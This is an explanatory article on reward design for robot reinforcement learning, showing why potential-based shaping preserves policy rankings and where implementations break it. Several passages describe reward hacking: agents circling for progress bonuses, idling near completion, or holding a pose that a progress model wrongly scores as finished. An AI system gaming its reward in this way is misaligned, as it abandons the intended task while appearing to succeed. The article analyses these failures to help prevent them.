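# Combining sparse success rewards with progress estimates learned from video: potential-based shaping and its limits

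## Progress estimates, success rewards and the problem of combining them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error from a numerical reward. For robots, choosing the reward is a large part of the work. An engineer can reward the agent only when the task is complete, which is simple to specify but gives the agent little to learn from, or can also reward it for getting closer, which requires a measure of closeness. Several research groups now get that measure by training a model on videos of people or robots completing tasks. The model gives an image or clip a score, called a progress estimate, for how far the task has advanced towards completion, usually from 0 to 1. The estimate can be wrong, and an agent that trains on it alone may learn to produce scenes that look nearly finished without completing the task. A common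 remedy is to add the progress estimate to a sparse reward, which is given only for real completion. There are several ways to add it, and the formulas for two of them differ only by a factor close to 1.

### The basic terms

Suppose a robot arm has to insert a peg into a hole. At each time step, the state s of the arm and its surroundings consists of the joint angles, the position of the peg and anything else that affects what happens next. Robot learning systems often treat a camera image as the state, though an image can leave out things that matter, such as whether the peg has jammed. The agent picks an action a, such as a small movement of the gripper. The arm and its surroundings then move to a new state s′, and the agent receives a reward r. The rule that turns states into actions is called the policy, and in practice it is usually a neural network.

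One attempt at the task is an episode, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, often close to 1. If γ is 0.99 and the only reward is a 1 on insertion, an insertion at step 50 gives a return of 0.61 and one at step 100 gives 0.37, so discounting alone gives the faster policy a higher return. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

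An episode can end in two ways. It can reach a terminal state, such as the peg being inserted, which ends the task and leaves no further reward to earn. Or a time limit of, say, 200 steps can cut the episode off before the task is finished, perhaps when the peg is a centimetre above the hole and would have gone in with a few more steps. The distinction matters to any algorithm that estimates future reward. Many do so with a second network, the critic, which predicts the return still to come from a given state. When an action leads to a better outcome than the critic predicted, the algorithm makes that action more probable.

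The success reward is 1 on the step that completes the insertion and 0 on all others. Assigning it requires a success detector to establish that the peg is in. The detector may be the internal state of a simulator, a sensor, a person or a trained classifier.

### How a model learns progress from video

The simplest way to estimate progress is to train a network using only recordings of successful attempts. If the frames of a successful insertion are numbered from 0 to M, the network learns to predict i/M from the image in frame i. An image that resembles the middle of the demonstrations will then score about 0.5.

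Most systems refine this. *PROGRESSOR*, by Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, gives its model three frames from one video: an initial frame i, a current frame j and a goal frame g. It labels the current frame's progress as |j − i| / |g − i|. If the initial frame is frame 10, frame 30 has the label 0.5 when the goal is frame 50 and 0.25 when the goal is frame 90. Because the goal frame identifies the task, one model can serve many tasks. The model outputs a normal distribution over progress because camera motion and repeated movements make a frame's position uncertain even in a good recording.

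*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from keyframes that human annotators use to divide each demonstration into sub-tasks. It samples the same number of points from each sub-task before applying the i/M label, so that a slow approach does not take up most of the scale. The model then learns from pairs of "before" and "after" images. If progress rises between them, the label is the share of the remaining distance that the robot has covered, and if progress falls, it is the share of the earlier gain that the robot has lost, with a negative sign. A move from 0.4 to 0.7 gets the label 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and the reverse move gets −0.3/0.7, or about −0.43. This normalisation keeps the running total between 0 and 1, whereas adding up predicted plain differences along an episode accumulates small errors that can push the total outside that range.

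Other methods use only the order of the frames. Rank2Reward, a predecessor that Ayalew and colleagues discuss, learns to rank the frames of a demonstration but needs a separate model for each task. Time-contrastive methods train a network to place frames from nearby moments close together in an abstract space and frames from distant moments far apart, then use the distance to a goal image to measure how much of the task remains. According to Ayalew and colleagues, the result can depend on the frame rate, and the distance is the same in both directions, which makes it a poor measure for tasks where undoing a step is much easier than doing it.

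Labels of this kind rest on the assumption that a demonstration moves steadily forward. An operator who holds the peg above the hole for three seconds while checking the alignment makes no progress in that time, yet the labels keep rising. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this confusion of elapsed time with progress as a weakness of time-based supervision. In the paper's own labels, each annotated stage of a task has a fixed share of the total progress, and the value falls during intervals that annotators have marked as errors. These labels follow the task more closely but require much more human annotation. The paper also describes a problem that better labels do not solve. A gripper above the hole may be about to insert the peg, or it may be withdrawing after the insertion. If the recent history does not show which is happening,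 a model trained to minimise squared error tends to predict a value between the two correct ones, which is wrong in either case.

A progress estimate can be learned from human video because it needs only images. Imitating a demonstration directly also requires the actions, meaning the motor commands at each step, and a video of someone cooking contains none. Ayalew and colleagues could therefore train on EPIC-KITCHENS, a large collection of head-camera recordings from kitchens. Tan and colleagues combined first-person human recordings with video of real and simulated robots to assemble more than 3,400 hours, which is more than most laboratories could collect on their own robot arms.

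These recordings contain few failures. Early in training, a policy acts almost at random and soon reaches states that no demonstrator visited, such as the peg lying on the floor, the gripper pressing it against the table next to the hole, or the forearm blocking the camera. The model has to extrapolate on such images, and Tan and colleagues warn that it may give spuriously high scores in unseen regions. These errors are more dangerous than scores that are too low, which only steer the agent away from states that might have been useful. Scores that are too high attract the agent, because reinforcement learning searches for high reward and will find the model's overestimates as readily as real progress.

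Experiments give this worry some support, but the evidence is mixed. When Ayalew and colleagues trained simulated robots on six tasks, a time-contrastive reward learned only from expert demonstrations failed on all of them, which they attributed to the gap between the demonstrations and the agent's own behaviour. Yet a version of their own estimate that was also left uncorrected during training beat every rival method on two of the six tasks, opening a drawer and reaching for a target. How badly a score fails away from the demonstrations evidently depends on the task and the model as well as on the missing data.

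One could add failures to the training videos, but they are scarce. Some projects play demonstrations backwards to get examples of falling progress, but the result may be physically implausible, since a peg slipping from the gripper does not look like a careful pick-up in reverse. Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 3,156 robot episodes to fill the gap. Annotators marked 18 error intervals (461 frames) in the parcel-handling part and 400 (22,002 frames) in the medicine-bottle part. All the episodes, including those with mistakes, end in success. A model can learn from them what a slip and a recovery look like, but none of them ends in a near-miss, a state that looks complete or almost complete but does not meet the success condition.

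### Why a success reward alone learns slowly

Rewarding only insertion avoids these weaknesses, but it gives all unsuccessful episodes the same score. An attempt in which the peg scraped the rim of the hole and one in which the arm never came near it both have a return of 0. Until the first success, the algorithm has no basis for favoring one over the other. If an untrained policy inserts the peg by luck once in a thousand episodes, and an episode takes 30 seconds, the robot works for more than eight hours on average before it receives any information from the reward. In tasks with several stages, where the policy must get lucky several times in a row, the wait can become impractically long.

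Even after a first success, the agent must still work out which of its many actions led to it. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), explains this problem using a simulated bicycle that she and her colleagues had trained an agent to balance. The agent turns the handlebars a little one way, a little the other way and back again, and then the bicycle falls over. One of these movements may have caused the fall while another delayed it, and a single punishment at the end does not indicate which movement did which.

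Randløv's agent received the lean of the bicycle, its rate of change and acceleration, and the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars. It controlled the torque on the handlebars and could shift its weight sideways. The only feedback was a punishment for falling. The longest ride in the first 151 attempts was 7 metres. Averaged over 40 agents, it took about 500 falls before an agent could stay upright for 1,000 seconds, at which point training stopped. Randløv attributes the slow learning partly to the sparse feedback. The bicycle was still a favourable case, because a later fall reduces the discounted return less. Even the first attempts, which all end in a fall, therefore differ in score, whereas early attempts at the peg task do not.

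Randløv also gives the best reason for keeping sparse feedback. The person who sets the reward does not need to know how to do the task, only which states are good and which to avoid. For example, an engineer can reward the peg being in the hole without specifying how to get it there.

### Why progress alone invites reward hacking

A progress estimate does distinguish an attempt that scrapes the rim from one that waves at the ceiling. But if it replaces the success reward, it also defines the task. The agent may then get a high measured reward without doing what anyone intended, which is called reward hacking.

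In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), an agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Shaping, a term from behavioural psychology, here means giving extra reward for steps in the right direction. The agent received a bonus for progress towards the goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly. A loop brings the bicycle back to where it was, so it can produce a net gain only if the penalty for riding away from the goal is smaller than the reward for riding towards it. No learned model was involved and the distance was measured correctly, so the fault lay entirely in how the agent was rewarded for progress.

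DeepMind (2020) describes a failure similar to the bicycle example. An agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and going in circles became the optimal policy. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known failures of this type to the form of the added reward and proved that another form leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

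With a progress estimate, the agent does not need the loop, because it can collect more reward by standing still than by finishing the task. Suppose the agent receives the estimate as its reward at every step, the estimate is 0.9 when the peg rests on the rim and 1 when it is in, and insertion ends the episode. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, resting on the rim forever gives a discounted return of 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90, while inserting the peg gives a single reward of 1. The optimal policy is therefore never to insert the peg, even though the progress estimate is reasonable.

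The better choice in this example depends on whether the episode ends at insertion. If it continues, a peg in the hole earns 1 per step, or 100 in total, and finishing is again the better choice. But a modest error in the estimate can then remove that advantage. If the model also gives 1 to a peg just beside the hole, the agent has no reason to prefer the hole. Neither failure is inevitable. Ayalew and colleagues trained policies on the estimate alone, minus a penalty for uncertainty, with good results on most of their simulated tasks. They also kept correcting the model during training by lowering its scores for the agent's own attempts.

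*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical study of when one reward can safely stand in for another, gives a more general argument for caution. It sets demanding standards for a safe substitute and suggests that learned rewards are perhaps best seen as aids to learning a policy, with something else specifying the goal. The study acknowledges that its definitions are conservative and that this weakens the conclusion. Still, combined rewards are meant to divide the roles in this way, with the success reward specifying the task and the progress estimate helping the agent learn it.

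### Four combinations

R is the success reward for the step from s to s′, and Φ(s) is the progress estimate in state s. In the theory of shaping, Φ is a potential, a number assigned to each state. The raw progress reward at each step is the estimate. A difference reward is the change in the estimate, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Potential-based shaping multiplies the new estimate by the discount factor before subtracting the old one. An auxiliary reward is any dense reward D without the potential-based form, added to R with a weight w that the engineer chooses. D may be the estimate, its change or something else computed from it, so the raw and difference rewards are special cases with w = 1.

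The table shows how much each combination adds to R when a step raises the progress estimate from 0.60 to 0.65, leaves it at 0.90, or lowers it from 0.65 to 0.60. The discount factor is 0.99, and the auxiliary reward uses D = Φ(s′) and w = 0.1.

| Combination | Total reward for the step | Advance | Standstill | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw progress reward | R + Φ(s′) | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Difference reward | R + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
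| Potential-based shaping | R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0.0435 | −0.009 | −0.056 |
| Weighted auxiliary reward | R + wD | 0.065 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

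## Why potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged

Of the four combinations in the table, only potential-based shaping has a general guarantee that the robot will not learn to prefer a nearly finished task to a finished one. Ng and colleagues proved the guarantee in 1999 with a few lines of algebra, which are easiest to follow in a case small enough to work out by hand.

### A robot that can wait or try

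Suppose the robot is holding the peg on the rim of the hole, in a state with a progress estimate of 0.9. There is no time limit, and the discount factor is 0.99. The robot can wait forever without changing the state, or it can try to push the peg in. With probability p the peg goes in, and the episode ends at progress 1 with a success reward of 1. Otherwise the peg slips and rolls off the table, and the episode ends at progress 0 with no success reward.

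Under the success reward alone, waiting earns 0 and trying earns p on average, so trying is better whenever p is above 0, even if it works only once in a thousand attempts. This is because the success reward contains no penalty for losing a peg. An engineer who wants to discourage lost pegs has to add that penalty to the success reward.

Adding the raw progress reward reverses the choice, because waiting with the peg on the rim then earns 90, as in the earlier example. A successful attempt earns 1 for success and 1 for the final progress, and a failed one earns nothing, so trying is worth 2p. Even a robot that is certain to succeed earns 45 times as much by leaving the peg on the rim.

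### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such a task: a set of states and actions, the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state, a reward R and a discount factor γ. Potential-based shaping changes only the reward. For a step from s to s′ the agent receives R + F, where

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For any fixed, bounded potential Φ, the process with reward R + F has the same optimal policies as the process with reward R. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace this idea to work by Porteus in 1975, which Ng and colleagues re-established in 1999 and extended with a partial converse.

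To prove it, take any episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, and add up the shaping rewards with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of each state between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs, so the two terms cancel. The potential of s₁, for example, is multiplied by +γ when the agent arrives there and by −γ when it leaves. This cancellation, called telescoping, leaves only the terms for the first and last states.

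The factor γ inside F makes the terms match. A reward at step t carries the weight γ^t, and the extra γ raises the weight of the arrival term to γ^(t+1), the same weight as the departure term one step later. Tan and colleagues, who use a video-trained progress estimate as Φ, derive the same formula differently. They take the change in a discounted continuous-time potential, e^(−λt)Φ, over one control step of length h, which gives γ = e^(−λh). A robot whose control step is halved should therefore use √γ in place of γ in both the return and the shaping reward.

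If the episode never ends, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to nothing. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of at most 1, it is below 0.37 after 100 steps and below 0.007 after 500. If the episode reaches a terminal state, the term vanishes at once, provided that terminal states have potential 0. Either way the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), and the shaped return G′ is

G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because the episode starts in s₀ before the agent acts. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from the return of every course of action.

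For the robot on the rim, that amount is 0.9. Waiting is no longer attractive, because each step gives 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009, and the discounted sum over an endless wait is −0.009/0.01 = −0.9. If the robot tries, the potential drops from 0.9 to 0 whether it succeeds or fails, so it receives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on success and −0.9 on failure, which averages p − 0.9. Trying is therefore better by exactly p, as it was under the success reward.

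The same algebra removes the incentive behind Randløv and Alstrøm's circling bicycle. Suppose the robot repeatedly lowers the peg a little, raising the estimate from 0.60 to 0.65, and lifts it again. An agent that receives a bonus for each rise and no penalty for each fall earns 0.05 per round. If it continues forever, its discounted total is 2.5, more than it could get for inserting the peg. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) make the same calculation for a simulated agent that gets a bonus for reducing its straight-line distance to a goal. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells earns the agent about 2.0, of the same order as the return for reaching the goal.

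Under potential-based shaping, the peg's downward movement earns 0.0435 and the upward movement −0.056, so one round has a discounted sum of −0.012. A robot that stood still at 0.60 for the same two steps would get exactly the same sum. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that this result is often misread. Individual steps around a loop can still have positive shaping rewards, as the downward movement does here. The theorem rules out only an agent raising its total return by looping.

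Many learning algorithms work with the value of single actions instead of the return of whole episodes. Q(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. Since the shaping rewards from s onwards add up to −Φ(s) along every possible future, the shaped value is

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

One can confirm this for the optimal values without summing over an episode. The optimal value of an action equals its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Inserting Q − Φ into this equation for the shaped process gives

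R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[max Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)] = R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s).

The potential of s′ cancels within a single step, and the average of the right-hand side is Q(s, a) − Φ(s), as required. For example, if an attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, trying now is worth 0.3 and waiting one step before trying is worth 0.297. Shaping subtracts 0.9 from both values, giving −0.6 and −0.603, so trying now is still better by 0.003.

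The shift preserves the ranking of actions because it depends only on the state. Suppose a model also scored actions, giving 0.95 to trying and 0.90 to waiting, and those scores were used as an action-dependent potential. The two values would become −0.65 and −0.603, and an agent that picked the higher one would wait. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the correction for such potentials, which is to add Φ(s, a) back to each value before comparing the actions.

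### Every policy keeps its rank

Ng and colleagues stated the shift in Q for optimal policies and observed that it extends easily to all others. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write out the general version. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, then

J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)],

where the last term is the average potential of the starting states. It is the same for all policies, so the second-best policy remains second-best and the worst remains worst, with the same distances between them. The advantage of an action, meaning the difference between its value and the average value of the policy's actions in that state, does not change at all.

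Preserving the order of all policies matters more in practice than preserving the optimal one. As Skalse and colleagues point out, a reinforcement learning algorithm often has no guarantee of finding the best policy, and then the order of the others matters. A robot in the middle of training might hesitate, trying with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise waiting. If p = 0.3, its expected success reward is 0.1 × 0.3/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9) = 0.275, compared with 0 for endless waiting and 0.3 for trying at once. Shaping lowers all three values by 0.9, to −0.9 for waiting, −0.625 for hesitating and −0.6 for trying at once. A training run that moves from waiting towards trying at once therefore improves under both rewards.

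The proof does not require Φ to be a good measure of progress. If the model scored the rim at 0.2 instead of 0.9, waiting would earn −0.2 and trying would earn p − 0.2. If it scored the rim at −50, the returns would be 50 and p + 50. The difference is p in both cases. The weight of the shaping reward does not matter either, because multiplying F by ten is the same as multiplying Φ by ten, which gives another valid potential. No weight on the shaping reward can make waiting optimal, whereas the weight on an auxiliary reward can.

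The result also holds when the model gives spuriously high scores in unfamiliar scenes. Suppose the robot can also turn the peg so that it seems to be in the hole from the camera's position. The model scores this pose at 0.99, although the peg is no closer to going in, and the robot can hold the pose forever.

With the raw progress reward, holding the pose earns 99, so exploiting the model's mistake becomes the best policy available. With shaping, the first step into the pose earns 0.99 × 0.99 − 0.9 = 0.080, and each step after that earns −0.0099. These losses cancel the initial gain after nine steps. Over an endless episode the total is −0.9, the same as for waiting on the rim, so the robot gains nothing from the pose. But an agent that has seen only the first few steps of the pose has seen a net gain, and the theorem doesn't limit how long the agent will take to learn that the gain disappears.

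The 1999 theorem covers policies that choose actions from the full state, but a robot's policy may have only a camera image. Khabibullaev and Dandekar, whose agent sees only a small area around itself, note that telescoping extends the result to such policies. The sum of shaping terms collapses in every episode, however the agent chose its actions, so the returns of image-based policies also shift by the same constant and their ranking does not change. The best image-based policy may be worse than the best full-state policy, but it is still the best image-based policy after shaping.

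Shaping preserves the ranking of policies under R. If the success detector accepts a peg resting beside the hole, policies that leave it there rank highly under R, and shaping does not change their rank.

### What the difference reward optimises

The difference reward, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), looks like a harmless simplification. It is the natural way to reward progress, and with γ = 0.99 it differs from potential-based shaping by at most 0.01 per step. But its terms do not cancel when the return discounts them. Over an endless episode the discounted sum is

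Σ γ^t [Φ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)], summed from t = 0.

The potential of s₁ now enters with the weight 1 on arrival and −γ on departure, which leaves (1 − γ)Φ(s₁). For s₂ the weights are γ and −γ², which leaves (1 − γ)γΦ(s₂), and so on. Collecting the terms gives

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t−1) Φ(s_t), summed from t = 1.

The weights (1 − γ)γ^(t−1) add up to 1, so apart from the constant at the start, the agent maximises a weighted average of its progress over the whole future, with the near future weighted most heavily. The same formula covers an episode that ends in a terminal state if we treat the agent as staying there forever at its final progress.

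Tan and colleagues also derive this objective and conclude that the difference reward encourages stagnation, because an agent can prefer a safe state with high progress to a risky attempt at completion. Their argument depends on the risk. If the robot on the rim is certain to succeed, finishing raises its average progress from 0.9 to 1, so the difference reward favours finishing even without a success reward. Raw progress is far worse in this respect, because it favours waiting however easy the last step is. The difference reward can encourage stagnation when an attempt can destroy progress already made, as it can whenever the robot might drop what it is holding.

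In the example, waiting doesn't change progress, so it earns 0. Trying earns 0.1 on success and −0.9 on failure. If p is the probability of success, trying earns p − 0.9 on average, which beats waiting only when p is above 0.9. Adding the success reward raises the average to 2p − 0.9 and lowers the threshold to 0.45, so a robot that succeeds two times in five still earns more by waiting.

The table gives the expected returns for p = 0.3 under the success reward alone and with each kind of progress reward added. The last column holds for any p.

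| Reward | Wait forever | Hesitate | Try at once | Trying beats waiting if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 0 | 0.275 | 0.30 | p > 0 |
| With raw progress reward | 90 | 7.98 | 0.60 | never |
| With difference reward | 0 | −0.275 | −0.30 | p > 0.45 |
| With potential-based shaping | −0.90 | −0.625 | −0.60 | p > 0 |

The difference reward ranks the three policies in the opposite order from the success reward. If training with the difference reward worked as intended, it would make this robot steadily less likely to attempt the insertion.

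A larger success reward helps, but how large it must be depends on p. If success earns c instead of 1, trying is worthwhile when p is above 0.9/(1 + c). This means c must be above 2 when p = 0.3, and above 89 when p = 0.01. An engineer rarely knows p in advance, and p is likely to be small early in training.

Moving γ closer to 1 does not help, although it makes the two formulas more alike. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the potential-based reward into the difference reward and a per-step term, (γ − 1)Φ(s′). For a progress estimate between 0 and 1, this term is a small penalty at each step, proportional to the agent's estimated progress. At γ = 0.999 the penalty on the rim is 0.0009 instead of 0.009, but the effective horizon is ten times as long, so the discounted total is still 0.9. Omitting the term is therefore equally harmful at either value, and the threshold stays at 0.45.

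Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the numerical distance between two reward functions is a poor guide to whether they rank policies alike, which also applies to potential-based shaping. Multiplying a reward by a thousand moves it far from the original but leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. A tiny reward and its negative rank policies in opposite orders, even though they are numerically close.

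### Whether any other form is safe

The theorem also has a converse, which is weaker than readers often assume. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates it as follows: if the added reward F cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ, then there are some transition probabilities and some reward R for which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original one.

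The difference reward illustrates this, because no other potential can turn it into the required form. A step that leaves the state unchanged earns 0 under the difference reward and (γ − 1)Φ(s) under potential-based shaping, so the new potential would have to be 0 in every state. Every other step would then also earn 0, but under the difference reward some steps do not. By the converse, there must be a task in which the difference reward makes a policy optimal that is not optimal under the success reward. One such task is the wait-or-try task with p = 0.3, where the only optimal policy with the difference reward is to wait, which is the robot's worst option under the success reward.

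The converse shows only that each F that is not potential-based does harm in some task. The same F may be harmless in a particular task, as the difference reward is for a robot that succeeds more than 45 per cent of the time. Ng and colleagues therefore restrict the claim to cases in which one makes no further assumptions about the task. Bahrpeyma notes that no form other than potential-based shaping is safe for all transition dynamics, which does not mean that all useful shaping has to be potential-based.

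Other methods can also preserve the optimal policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method called PIES that gradually reduces an arbitrary added reward, so that the agent is training on the original reward by the end. The same paper reports that Harutyunyan and colleagues published a way to convert any added reward into potential-based form, with potentials that depend on actions and time, but that Behboudian and colleagues later showed the conversion can change the optimal policy.

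The converse also bears on Tan and colleagues' claim that three requirements uniquely determine the form of their reward: it should have the same optimal policy as the success reward, fit the usual discounted return, and be computable from a single step. Taken literally, this claim is too strong, since doubling the success reward also meets all three. The potential-based form is special because it can add arbitrary advice about states without changing the optimal policy, even when nobody has specified the task's dynamics. This is a better argument for their choice, since the dynamics are unspecified in most robot manipulation, where an engineer could not say how likely a peg is to slip.

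### Which other changes preserve the ranking

Skalse and Abate prove that, for given transition probabilities, two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and what they call S′-redistribution.

Redistribution means moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. If the probability of success p is 0.3, an engineer could give the robot a reward of 0.3 for every attempt, whether or not the peg goes in, instead of 1 for every success. The expected returns would be identical. But the engineer would have to know p, and the equivalence would end if p changed. If the gripper wore down and the true probability fell to 0.1, the robot would still receive 0.3 for each attempt. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics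 of a new environment differ from the old ones, two rewards that redistribution made equivalent in the old environment can differ by any amount in the new one. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because its proof doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. A potential that leaves the optimal policy unchanged in a simulator will also leave the real robot's optimal policy unchanged, even if the simulated friction was wrong.

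Many more changes to the reward are possible if they only have to preserve the optimal policies and not the ranking of the rest. For example, the reward could be 0 for the best action in every state and any negative number for every other action. The optimal policies would stay the same, but the ranking of the others could be arbitrary. Building this reward requires already knowing the best actions, so it is useless for learning them.

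Some algorithms add a bonus for choosing actions randomly so that the robot keeps exploring, which means the policy they aim for is not strictly optimal. Skalse and colleagues show that potential-based shaping also leaves this target policy unchanged, because it shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. Multiplying the reward by ten changes the target policy because it makes the bonus smaller relative to the reward. To keep the same target, an engineer needs to retune the bonus after rescaling the success reward, but not after adding shaping.

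Shaping preserves the ranking of policies but only partly preserves the ranking of individual episodes. If two episodes start in different states, shaping shifts their returns by different amounts. A failed attempt that began at progress 0.1 gets a return of −0.1, and one that began at 0.5 gets −0.5, although neither earned a success reward. This doesn't affect the comparison of policies, because every policy faces the same mixture of starting states, but it would mislead anyone who selected the best episodes by shaped return. The problem disappears if all starting states have the same potential.

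No such remedy exists for parts of episodes. Shaping changes the return of an n-step fragment by γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀), the two remaining terms of the telescoping sum, so the change depends on where the fragment stops. With γ = 0.99, suppose two ten-step fragments start at progress 0.2 and earn no success reward. The one that stops at 0.9 gets a shaped return of 0.61, and the one that stops at 0.3 gets 0.07. The difference comes entirely from the progress estimate. The same problem affects episodes cut off by a time limit.

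## Where implementations break the conditions of the theorem

The proof works because all intermediate potentials cancel. Training code that looks reasonable can still break this cancellation and leave an extra term in the return. If the agent can influence that term, the ranking of policies can change. For the robot on the rim, at progress 0.9, correct shaping makes trying to insert the peg better than waiting whenever the success probability p is above 0. Most of the mistakes below raise that threshold, and the increase measures their effect.

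### Terminal states

The theorem requires a potential of 0 in every terminal state, successful or not. Bahrpeyma credits this condition to Grześ (2017), who showed that violating it changes the solution the learner converges to. A progress model trained on successful videos gives a finished task a score of about 1, so the code has to replace the model's score with 0 whenever an episode ends.

If the terminal potential is not set to 0, the return keeps the term γ^T Φ(s_T). Suppose the robot has a third option, to lay the peg beside the hole and let go. This ends the episode in a near-miss that the model scores at 0.95. The near-miss gets no success reward, but the terminal potential brings its return to 0.99 × 0.95 − 0.9 = 0.0405. An attempt to insert the peg now earns 1.09 on success and −0.9 on failure, or 1.99p − 0.9 on average, where p is the probability of success. The near-miss is therefore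 the better choice when p is below about 0.47. With the terminal potential at 0, the near-miss earns −0.9, the same as waiting.

If the agent stayed in the terminal state forever, it would lose (1 − γ)Φ at every step, and these losses would add up to exactly the amount it gained on arrival. Ending the episode prevents these losses, so the terminal potential is set to 0, which subtracts them all at once. Another constant does not work when episodes differ in length. If all terminal states had potential 1, even dropping the peg would earn 0.99 more than waiting forever. If they all had potential −1, trying would beat waiting only when p is above 0.99.

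The mistake is mild when success is the only way to end an episode, because each success is then worth about 2 instead of 1 and the ranking of policies does not change. The proof by Tan and colleagues lets the length of the episode go to infinity so that the last term vanishes. After 60 steps with γ = 0.99, however, the factor γ^T is still 0.55, so a finite episode also needs the terminal rule.

Setting the potential of every terminal state to 0 has a side effect when the other potentials are negative: any ending raises the potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use minus the remaining distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start, as the potential in a grid world where stepping into lava ends the episode. Halfway along the path, a step into lava earns about 0.5 in shaping reward, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Dying doesn't increase the total shaping reward over the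 episode, because the agent collects at once what it would have collected on the way to the goal. But the fatal step looks attractive to an agent that has not yet learned how much reward it would get by continuing.

Adding 1 to all non-terminal potentials reverses the sign of that final-step reward but leaves the ranking of policies the same. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that adding a constant c lowers the discounted total of every episode that reaches a terminal state by exactly c. An endless episode also loses c. Bahrpeyma warns that such a shift alters the incentive to end the episode, which is true only if the final step's reward is considered on its own.

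### Time limits

A time limit needs different treatment because it stops the episode in a state that is not terminal. If the robot waits for 100 steps and the code keeps the last potential, the return includes an extra 0.99^100 × 0.9 = 0.33. Waiting then earns −0.57 instead of −0.9, which is better than trying whenever the probability of success p is below about 0.33.

One fix is to treat the time limit as a real ending and set the last potential to 0. This preserves the ranking of policies for the 100-step task, but an agent that cannot observe the time step then loses 0.9 at a moment it cannot predict.

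The other repair is bootstrapping, in which the algorithm adds the critic's estimate of the return that would have followed the cut-off. If V(s) is the value of a state under the success reward, its value under the shaped reward is V(s) − Φ(s). The leftover term and the estimate add up to

γ^T Φ(s_T) + γ^T [V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)] = γ^T V(s_T).

The potential disappears, and the agent gets the return it could have expected without the cut-off. The two repairs do not combine. The table gives the error in the return of the robot that waits 100 steps, measured against the correct return for each treatment of the limit.

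| Potential at the cut-off | Without bootstrapping | With bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | +0.33 | 0 |
| Set to 0 | 0 | −0.33 |

Doing both subtracts the potential twice, which penalises the robot more the closer it is to completion when time runs out. A robot stopped at progress 0.9 loses 0.33, compared with 0.04 for one stopped at 0.1.

Bootstrapping removes the leftover only to the extent that the critic is accurate. A newly initialized critic might predict 0 for the rim, where the correct shaped value of waiting is −0.9. The whole leftover of 0.33 then remains until the critic improves. Methods that compare complete episodes without a critic cannot bootstrap, so they have to set the last potential to 0.

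A longer episode limit makes the problem smaller, by an amount that depends on the discount factor. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the last potential in episodes of up to 324 steps, where γ^324 is about 0.04. With potentials between −1 and 1, this changes the difference between any two policies' returns by at most 0.08. With γ = 0.999, γ^324 would be about 0.72.

### Discounts and chunks of actions

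Many robot policies output a chunk of movements and execute the whole chunk before processing the next image. Suppose a chunk lasts ten control steps and the learning algorithm treats it as one decision. If the discount is 0.99 per control step, it is 0.99^10 = 0.904 per decision, and the shaping reward must also use 0.904.

Suppose an engineer changes the discount in the return to 0.904 but leaves it at 0.99 in the shaping reward. Waiting on the rim still incurs a penalty of 0.009 per decision, but later penalties now count for much less, so waiting forever returns −0.009/(1 − 0.904), or about −0.09. Trying still earns p − 0.9, so waiting has the higher return unless p is above about 0.81.

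In general, if the shaping reward uses a factor g and the return uses γ, each decision adds an extra reward of (g − γ)Φ(s′), which is a raw progress reward with a small weight, here 0.086. The difference reward is the special case g = 1, so it has the same weakness.

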